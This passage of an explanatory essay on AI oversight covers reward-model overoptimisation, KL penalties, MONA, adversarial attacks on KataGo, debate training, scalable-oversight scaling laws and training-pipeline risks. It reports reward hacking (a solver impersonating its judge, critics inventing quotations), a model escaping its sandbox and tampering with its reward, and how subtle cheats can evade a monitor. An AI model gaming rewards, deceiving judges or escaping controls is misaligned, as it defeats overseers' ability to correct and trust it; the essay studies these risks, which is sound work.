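For best-of-n, the chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. For the KL penalty with an advantage of 14β, the exploit's weight is 10⁻⁶ × e¹⁴, or about 1.2, and all honest answers together have a weight of 1. The exploit's probability is therefore 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

The gap between 63% and 0.01% comes more from the settings than from the methods. Best-of-100 is as safe here as a quantiliser with q at 1%, because drawing n answers can't make any answer more than n times as likely. The KL penalty has no such fixed cap. Its effect depends on how much the helper overrates the exploit, and changes quickly once that amount approaches β log(1,000,000), or 13.8β.

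KL divergence is also a poor guide to this risk. Best-of-100 and a KL penalty with an advantage of 13β both give a divergence of about 3.6 nats, yet the exploit is about 3,000 times as likely under the penalty. KL divergence is an average over everything the model writes, so all of the permitted divergence can come from making one rare answer much more likely.

Developers can't know how far the helper will overrate an exploit nobody has seen, but they can limit the range of scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no answer's advantage can exceed 10β, and the chance of the exploit in this example stays at about 2%.

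A cap also limits rare good answers. If the base policy writes an ingenious defence plan once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q at 1% will produce it at most once in ten million. Amplification could help by making good answers common before selection starts. If a group writes a sound plan one time in ten, finding one takes only a handful of samples, and so few samples will rarely include a one-in-a-million exploit.

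However, the caps multiply if developers distil each round's output into the next base policy, much as small searches add up over rounds of imitative amplification. With q at 1%, three rounds could raise the exploit's frequency from one answer in a million to every answer, so developers would have to apply one limit to all the rounds combined.

### Where more optimisation makes answers worse

Real helpers have many flaws of unknown frequency, unlike the single exploit of known frequency in the example, so developers have to find out by experiment how much optimisation a given helper can take. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring people's real preferences would have taken a great many labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on the gold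 model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers against these proxies using reward training or best-of-n sampling.

The gold score rose at first and later stalled or fell, even as the proxy's score kept improving. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*, and it can happen with either method. For reward training, they fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

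The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it was trained on. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, and the score returns to its starting value at log d = a/b. By this formula, a model loses all its gains from training once it has moved 7.4 times as many nats from the base policy as it had at the peak. This is only a property of the fitted curve, and fitted curves often fail outside the range of the data.

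*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concludes from these results that best-of-n does about as well as reward training while staying closer to the base policy. But each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers, so reaching ten nats takes roughly 60,000 answers per question. FAR AI's post suggests distilling the winning answers into a model instead, but the model would also learn any exploits among them.

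### How much feedback a given limit needs

A developer who wants to set a limit would like to know how it should depend on the amount of human feedback. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean rule. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They treat the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons between pairs of answers, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, and K is the permitted KL divergence. They prove that no method of using the comparisons can raise the expected quality by more than

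σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A general inequality about averages implies here that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). If K is limited to eight nats, for example, the gain cannot exceed four standard deviations.

The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. On average, about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the question, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Once K exceeds log(2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit on real quality, though it may still raise the score.

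K should therefore grow with the logarithm of pM, so one extra nat of optimisation requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and five extra nats require about 150 times as many.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with current open models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to generate up to 300,000 comparisons covering 1,000 user prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of samples.

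With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The result held with an idealised KL penalty in place of best-of-n, and with labels so noisy that about a third were different. A curve in log M fits the smallest proxy about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

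These are good measurements of how slowly extra feedback improves results, but they don't show developers where to stop optimising. The researchers located each peak using the gold score, which a developer with only the helper's score can't see. The judge was again a model, and no main system was trained. The best-of-n and penalised policies both chose among answers that the base model had already written, so nothing in the experiment could learn to write a new kind of exploit.

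### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

The bound of σ√(2K) depends on the normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. If the helper's errors are also normal, with a standard deviation of 1, the same bound implies that a limit of 0.028 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.24.

With *heavy-tailed* errors, huge mistakes are still rare but much more likely than with light-tailed ones, and a small KL divergence from the base policy no longer protects against them. If a helper overrates an answer by more than t with probability 1/t², it overrates one answer in a trillion by more than a million points. A model could behave exactly like the base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise give one of these answers. Its KL divergence would be at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or 0.028 nats, yet its average score would rise by about 1,000 points with no real improvement.

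Making the penalty larger does not solve this. In the formula for the penalised optimum, Z is the base policy's average of exp(R/β), which for errors of this type is infinite at every positive β, so no penalty gives a stable optimum. A real model has a finite range of outputs and its scores have a maximum, but the optimum may still consist almost entirely of the helper's worst mistakes. Limiting the range of scores removes the tail, as does a quantiliser, which uses only the order of the scores, not their size.

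A different problem is that the penalty measures the model's distance from a base policy that imitates people, whereas developers want to keep the model close to what a sensible person would do. If a person would never switch off an alarm to stop it sounding, a model that does so has an infinite KL divergence from that person. But the base policy is trained on a limited number of examples, so it should leave some probability for behaviour that isn't in them. If it gives switching off the alarm a one-in-a-million chance, a model can do it every time with a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats. Averaged over a record of 1,000 words, that is about 0.014 nats per word, which would look like a very small change.

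The imitator will probably be least certain in situations where it has the fewest examples. If it gives the same action a 1% chance on a new kind of control panel, the penalty for taking that action falls to 4.6 nats. The penalty can therefore be weakest where people have the least experience of what the system will do. Adam Gleave, the first author of FAR AI's post, has pointed out that if the base policy already behaves badly, a strong penalty holds the trained model close to that bad behaviour.

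### Limiting how far ahead training looks

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits how far ahead training optimises, whereas the limits so far restrict how strongly it selects. In a multi-step task, ordinary reward training credits an early step for the rewards that follow it. The system can therefore learn to prepare an exploit in one step and collect the reward in a later one, even if each step looks harmless or merely odd.

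*MONA* cuts this connection. Each step earns

reward = immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects. Training maximises this sum for each step by itself, and the actual results of later steps don't count towards earlier ones. The system can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

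Suppose that a model first writes a checklist for a network plan and then writes the plan, which the helper scores against the checklist. The model might produce one of three checklists:

| Checklist | Score that the plan later earns | Overseer's approval of the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Nearly empty | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Looks thorough but leaves out the routers | 0.9 | 0.9 |

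Ordinary reward training favours the nearly empty checklist, because any plan will satisfy it. Under *MONA*, that checklist gets almost no reward. The overseer only has to see that it is not a useful checklist, without recognising it as the start of an exploit. *MONA* argues that the system also has no reason to adopt opaque multi-step strategies, since they would bring no extra approval and would probably have drawbacks.

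But *MONA*'s method favours the checklist that leaves out the routers, because the overseer overrates it on sight. The paper presents the method as a trade that reduces hacking over many steps but leaves hacking within one step, which it considers easier to deal with. That seems plausible for a short step that an overseer can read carefully. It is less clear when one step is a long document, or when the search for approved steps is strong, since the overseer's approval can be exploited like any other rating. The system also gets no credit for a step whose value the overseer can't foresee, so it may miss good strategies that ordinary training would find.

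Developers can combine this method with the others. A KL penalty or a small n could limit the search within each step, and an amplified overseer might estimate a step's consequences more accurately.

### Correcting the helper and starting again

So far the helper has stayed the same throughout training. Developers can also keep correcting it with new human feedback, as Christiano and colleagues did, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the main system may exploit the helper faster than people can respond.

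Searching for a helper's errors in advance can delay the point at which its signal misleads. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a separate model to write poor answers that are unlike the reward model's training data but that the reward model scores highly. This search reliably found such answers even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding them to the reward model's training data made later reward training more stable. The method deliberately optimises against the helper, but does so separately from the main system's training and uses the results to train the helper. It can repair only the kinds of error that the search finds.

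Even if developers correct the helper quickly, the main system has already received some reward for the exploit. FAR AI's post therefore suggests periodically resetting the main system to an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its parameters, and training it again with the corrected helper. The helper then only has to avoid being exploited the same way twice, whereas without resets it has to resist each exploit the first time. Developers can also compare the two training runs. If the main system develops very differently under the older and newer helpers, one of them may have been rewarding an exploit, and the differences would show developers where to look for it.

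In the comments under the post, Gleave describes a stricter version. Developers train the main system on the current reward model, collect people's judgements of the result, update the reward model, and go back to the last checkpoint. They repeat this until people approve of the result, then move on. The version they keep should never have been rewarded for behaviour that people recognise as wrong.

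Gleave expects this procedure to need much more feedback than ordinary training. If a helper had 50 separate flaws and each run exposed one, developers would throw away 50 runs before keeping one. He suggests measuring the slowdown to estimate how serious the helper's weakness is. The procedure also relies on people to decide which run to keep. A run whose exploits fool both people and the helper will pass, and repeating the attempt until people approve gives such a run more chances to appear.

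### Does a weak helper only cost more feedback?

In the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't need a helper that can withstand attack. As long as people keep correcting the reward model, it only has to be right about the answers the main system is currently producing, and after each round of feedback the main system can safely be optimised a little further. On this view, a weak helper makes training less *sample-efficient*, so it needs more human judgements to reach the same result.

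Greenblatt expects this cost to stay manageable because larger models have tended to need less feedback and companies have a strong incentive to reduce that need further. He thinks the same reasoning covers debate and other schemes in which models help people to judge. He accepts that it holds only if people themselves can withstand the main system's attempts to mislead them.

Gleave largely accepts this description. He agrees that for ordinary training on human feedback the problem is one of sample efficiency, and that at worst the main system would move from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. However, he thinks the amount of feedback needed could grow exponentially rather than linearly. In a hypothetical case where a helper's judgement depends on 20 yes-or-no features of an answer, people may need to make about a million corrections if they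 have to correct each combination separately, but 20 may be enough if the helper draws the right general lesson each time. If the amount needed is exponential, Gleave observes, developers might as well drop the reward model and let people score every answer.

As evidence, he notes that deliberately training models against attacks makes them harder to fool but still leaves them vulnerable. He sees no reason why training in which exploits come up only by accident should do better. The result by Aouad and colleagues gives his worry some support, since the number of comparisons in it grows exponentially with the amount of safe optimisation. But their theorem assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing anything about how good the answers are. Greenblatt's argument depends on choosing them during training in response to what the main system does, which the theorem doesn't cover.

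Greenblatt also pointed out that training on human feedback was already commercially popular and didn't seem to be held back by sample efficiency. Gleave replied that people mostly see the tasks on which the method succeeded. It may work well when the base policy already has the ability and training only brings it out. Teaching a system to do something better than any human example could take far more steps, and more feedback than people can supply. Developers would then face strong economic pressure to rely on a reward model anyway.

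They also discussed *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the main system on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Greenblatt thought that this should remove Gleave's worry about ordinary training on human feedback, since there is no longer a helper to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in an implicit form, and suggested repeating the experiments of Gao and colleagues to check. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did much the same thing in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reward training described the results well. Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious thing to exploit, did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Gleave's guess therefore looks right, at least with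 GPT-4 as the judge. Training without a reward model avoids one component that can fail, but the main system still has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons.

Gleave also worries that rewarding an exploit may have lasting effects. If training has strengthened a part of the system that works against its developers, later corrections might remove that part, or might only teach it to fool the training process better. Greenblatt doubts that briefly exploiting a reward model would much affect how a system behaves elsewhere. He expects most such failures to be harmless and to occur early enough for developers to fix them. Gleave says this disagreement isn't central to his view, and that he would still worry about exploitable oversight even if developers restarted the main system from scratch after every correction.

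The disagreement matters more once people can't judge the answers themselves. Gleave thinks the sample-efficiency argument then fails, because people can't correct the helper reliably, however many judgements they make. He considers one possible solution, in which the helper replies "I don't know" to anything suspicious and a group of people and models decides those cases. Detecting an exploit may well be easier than resisting it, but he regards even detection as unsolved.

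## What have experiments shown about helpers under optimisation pressure?

So far, only argument supports the claim that iterated amplification steers optimisation pressure away from exploits. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes the claim without an experiment, and the 2018 amplification experiments could not test it because their hand-written splitter had no way to avoid a risky subquestion. A direct test might give a model a known weakness, let it split questions for copies of itself, and count how often the copies ran into that weakness under imitation and under reward training. The experiments below instead put other helpers under pressure, usually more than imitation should create, so they are better evidence of how easily a helper breaks than of whether amplification would break it.

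### Go programs as amplified networks

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is the system most similar to amplification that researchers have attacked at length. Its neural network mainly predicts which move to play in a position and who will win. Before moving, KataGo searches a tree of possible continuations, running the network on the positions it reaches. The size of this search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions in the tree. The search usually finds a better move than the network alone. KataGo trains the network to predict the outcome of the search, then repeats the process with the improved network.

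This loop is much like AlphaGo Zero's, which Christiano and colleagues compared with their own. Search corresponds to amplification, because it calls one network many times, and training corresponds to distillation. So if amplification repairs a network's blind spots, an attack that beats the network alone should fail once search is added, which can be tested.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo. Each opponent started with random play and learned only from its own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's parameters. In its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained each opponent against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as it started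 to win.

One opponent learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The opponent secured one corner, left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, and passed as soon as KataGo did. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the network without search, but only about 15% when KataGo searched with eight visits per move. When the opponent simulated KataGo's search in full, it won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a search of 32 positions was enough to defeat the attack. Search presumably works well here because KataGo's mistaken pass loses the game as soon as the opponent also passes, so the search tree contains the final score.

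The researchers next stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The pass attack then lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another opponent, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects its mistake only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this ring attack. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, it lost 72% of 50 games. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives an earlier figure of 76%, a difference of two games in 50. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with records of the games, lists positions in which KataGo missed the correct move even with a billion visits.

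A likely reason is that most branches of the tree end in an evaluation by the same network. If the network evaluates rings incorrectly, a larger tree mostly repeats that error until some branch reaches the capture itself. Voting among copies of a model has the same limitation when the copies share a flaw.

Amateurs beat both of these opponents, which win only because KataGo has flaws they can exploit. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before. This is some of the best evidence for the idea behind input control, since it suggests that a serious weakness can stay harmless for years if nothing selects inputs to trigger it. That changed after one successful search. A Go expert on the team studied the opponent's games, then used the ring attack without a computer's help and won more than 90% of games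 against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

### Defended Go programs

In response, KataGo's developer began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon failed, winning none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others against newly trained opponents.

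New versions of the ring attack beat the retrained KataGo, and so did an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot take one back because of a rule against repeating positions. The developer added examples of these attacks to KataGo's training as well, but a further ring attack still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

Another defence used nine rounds of training. Each round trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the new KataGo. By the end, KataGo could usually beat every earlier opponent, but not the latest one or some it had never met.

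| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No search | Early pass | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Original | 4,096 | Ring | 14% | 97% |
| Original | 10 million | Ring | 14% | 72% |
| December 2023, after training on ring positions | 512 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | Ring, by the latest opponent | 26% | 42% |
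| After nine rounds of defence | 512 | Ring, by a new opponent | Under 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 4,096 | Ring, by the same new opponent | Under 5% | 4% |

The remaining defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small local areas. Its developer had suggested that this might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which does not work this way. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when it searched enough, but it lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack.

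These results bear on the disagreement between Greenblatt and Gleave about whether developers can keep a weak helper reliable by correcting it. People see the various ring attacks as close variations on one idea and find them all about equally easy to counter. KataGo learned to counter each variation it trained on, but this did not prepare it for the next. Gleave worried that a helper might need a separate correction for each form of an exploit, and KataGo did. The corrections still made the ring attack harder to carry out at high visit counts, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways of finding attacks might let a defender train on enough of them.

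The analogy with amplification is limited in an important way, because each of these opponents was trained to win by any means, and therefore to find failures, whereas imitative amplification trains nothing to do this. The experiments show that an attacker can exploit a network even after amplification and distillation, but not whether a splitter meant to produce useful answers would ever steer its copies into such a failure. They apply more directly to approval-based amplification, which does reward such failures. Tree search is also a simple kind of amplification. A person splitting a question can notice that something looks odd and change the method, but also has far more possible next steps to consider than a Go player.

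### A judge under reward training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary alignment training. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is reward training with a language model as the judge. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a main system on competition mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers to measure exploitation, and trained on them only in one comparison run.

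The main system was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the researchers kept its parameters fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. The main system started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

In the baseline, the main system writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward, r, is the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the main system also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. The same model learns both roles, receiving r as the solver and 1 − r as the critic. The judge sees only what the model writes openly in each role.

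To detect exploitation, the researchers tracked the judge's *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of these and 15 of the wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.49. If it later accepts 68 correct and 27 wrong solutions, its accuracy falls only to 71%, but its MCC falls to 0.15. MCC therefore shows much more clearly than accuracy that the judge has begun to accept nearly everything.

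In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% almost all did. Under debate, the judge's MCC took much longer to fall, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

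| Training method | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers. Its accuracy plateaued about 40% of the way through training, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why. They consider the lack of decline more useful than the higher peak, because developers without verified answers can't tell when to stop training.

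Part of this stability may come from weaker optimisation rather than the critic. To keep debate training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Each step therefore pushed the solver less towards solutions that the judge liked, which would delay exploitation even if the critiques were useless. Weaker optimisation can't easily explain the higher peak, but that result is small and based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run on verified answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

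Gains on the training problems carried over to new problems better when the judge supplied the reward than when verified answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's flaws are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a phrase that fools the judge on one problem will probably fool it on the next. Choosing the problems carefully, without controlling what else the judge reads, would do little to prevent this.

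### Restrictions on the critic

The critic is under optimisation pressure too, and it can win by misleading the judge about a correct solution. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues believe that players trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for critiques that exceeded the limit.

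The limits kept the game balanced, but they may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, and they did not make the critic honest. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, the reward had overridden this instruction, and the critic rarely conceded anything and sometimes objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a number had to be real. In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, debate training also improved the solver's accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

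The researchers then tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for that directly. Being able to recognise a false argument may therefore not be enough to refute it before a weak judge, which is a problem for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

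Attempts to make the judge's task easier without a trained critic did worse. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the solver exploited it faster than in the baseline. When the solver had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. This suggests that presenting an exploit in small pieces does not remove it, although the judge still read the whole solution, unlike a low-bandwidth overseer. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline.

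Unlike input control, debate still rewards models for exploiting the judge, but it adds a critic that is rewarded for exposing exploits. The critic can help against exploits that developers have not anticipated, but only while it is better at finding them than at inventing its own.

Theorists have looked for rules of debate that reward honesty at equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing strategy. A 2025 method called prover-estimator debate does this for claims that split into subclaims without depending too heavily on any one of them. Its guarantee holds only on average over many claims, and the critic's winning reply may depend on the other debater's strategy in a complicated way. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for the same class of problems, showing that honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual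 claim, whatever the other does. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so a critic who picks one at random finds a lie about a quarter of the time. If the debater says only 50 do, one wrong paper would overturn the claim, and the critic wins by showing that the argument is this fragile. With three levels of subclaims like these, about 300 repeated debates would catch a dishonest debater 99% of the time, while checking every subclaim at the bottom would take almost a million checks. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy, and the critics that Google DeepMind trained did not become honest. The proof also models human judgement as a fixed source of answers, so it offers no protection when people reliably misjudge a final subclaim.

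### More time to think

A helper that thinks for longer might be harder to fool, but in Go the benefit depends heavily on the attack. A search of eight visits was enough to stop most early-pass wins, while multiplying the search by about 2,400 lowered the original ring attack's win rate only from 97% to 72%. After KataGo had trained through nine rounds of defence, eight times as much search cut the new opponent's win rate from 81% to 4%, but a different ring attack still won 42% of games against far more search. Thinking time seems to help most when the underlying network already judges the situation roughly correctly. Tseng and colleagues use improvement with more thinking time as one of their tests of robustness, and none of their defended programs reliably passed it.

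In the debate study on language models, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The solver then exploited it faster. A critique slowed this down, although the critic often won by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could also write a rebuttal, its accuracy was almost as high as with the standard judge and a critique alone. Extra rounds of debate may therefore make up for some of the reasoning that the judge can't do.

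This comparison changed the judge's reasoning and the length of its reply at the same time. It also took reasoning away from a judge that normally had it, so it does not show whether giving a capable judge more time would help.

A judge also may not use all the time it has. In the baseline with the standard judge, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and its checks became more superficial. The judge's parameters did not change, so the solutions it was given must have caused this. Optimisation had apparently found solutions that made the judge reason less. Developers who rely on longer reasoning for protection would need to set a minimum amount of checking and verify that the judge was not just repeating the solution at greater length.

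### Stronger systems and weaker overseers

Amplification is supposed to keep the overseer ahead of the model it trains. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate what happens if the overseer falls behind. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat oversight, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess:

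chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the overseer's rating at the game and E_H is its opponent's. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would win one game in 11. Skill at a particular game may not match general ability, so the study compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. It then used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

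| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because the judge chooses between two options, so guessing at random would succeed 50% of the time. Random players would almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better at debate, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, stronger attackers won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, but the working faults were no harder for the overseer to spot.

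Researchers told the models in these games to deceive their overseers but did not train them against those overseers. The estimates therefore leave out the search for exploits that reward training would add, and may be too optimistic about approval-based amplification. They may be too pessimistic about imitative amplification, in which nobody tells the stronger model to defeat the weaker one.

Engels and colleagues also consider a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer, much as each distilled model becomes the helper in the next round of amplification. The chain fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at every step. With ten steps and a 95% chance of success at each, the whole chain would succeed only about 60% of the time. Smaller steps are still worth taking if an overseer has the advantage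 over an opponent of equal general ability. If the opponent has the advantage, a single large step is better, because every extra step adds another contest that the overseer will probably lose. The estimates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

The researchers calculated these results for chains from the fitted curves and did not run a chain of models. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. In amplification, each model learns from the one before, so a flaw that one overseer misses may pass to its successor, which would then have trouble noticing it.

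## Where does optimisation pressure return in a real training pipeline?

Imitative amplification does not reward a model for exploiting the overseer, but developers also shape the finished model when they choose which questions to collect, which version of the splitter to use, when to stop training and which saved copy to release. They usually make these choices by comparing scores. Suppose they train two models to split questions about network defence and ask the overseer which one leads to better plans. If the overseer prefers the second because its subquestions draw out persuasive but false replies, and the developers choose it for that reason, they have selected an exploit without any reward training.

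### Outside text and tool results

People other than the developers write much of the text that a training run uses. Tools add to the problem, because a model that can search for documents partly chooses what it reads. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a page claiming that nobody can break into its routers, and the overseer gives high ratings to plans that cite the page. Reward training will make the model more likely to look it up. Although the manufacturer did not write the page to exploit the overseer, training has selected it for that effect. A model trained by imitation would look up the page only about as often as the overseer does.

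OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says developers should currently train frontier models without live internet access. The rule is mainly meant to contain the models, but it also prevents outsiders from changing what a model reads during the training run. Stored text can still be misleading, and another model may have written it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, deals with reward training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is under control. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines ask developers to track every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo its influence. In iterated amplification, each distilled model helps to produce the training data for the next, so developers who found a serious flaw in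 the third of ten models might have to discard the seven that followed.

### Which tasks enter the training mix

In reward training, a task usually comes as an *environment*, which includes the simulated surroundings and the program or model that scores the result. The algorithm works by comparing attempts, so it learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the tasks on which the model succeeds only some of the time.

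Keeping only the tasks on which a model earns some reward can favour flawed tasks. Suppose developers collect 1,000 very hard tasks, 50 of which have a scorer that accepts some wrong answers. The model correctly solves 100 of the sound tasks on some attempts, and earns some reward on all 50 flawed ones. If the developers keep only the tasks with some reward, 150 remain, and the flawed share rises from 5% to a third. The same could happen in imitative amplification if developers kept the questions on which splitting seemed to improve the answers most.

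Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep such flaws out. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but the problems included broken tasks and misconfiguration as well as reward hacking, so the figure doesn't show how many environments rewarded exploits. It put the flagged environments back only after fixing them. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

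To study the effects of such environments, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

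Greenblatt and Gleave disagree about whether exploiting a reward model affects how a system behaves elsewhere. Judging by this experiment, it can, at least after a lot of exploitation. But Greenblatt's doubt was about brief exploitation. All 80 environments were also exploitable, so the experiment provides little evidence about runs in which only a few are.

### Monitors during the run

Developers can also use a monitor to check for cheating during training. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

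In training, a monitor like this can become another helper under optimisation pressure, because cheats that it often misses can earn more reward than honest work. Suppose that honest work earns an average reward of 0.3, while a cheat earns 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor ends the task. If the monitor catches a crude cheat 90% of the time, that cheat earns 0.1 on average, and training favours honest work. A subtler cheat that the monitor catches half the time earns 0.5 on average, so training favours it over both honest work and the crude cheat.

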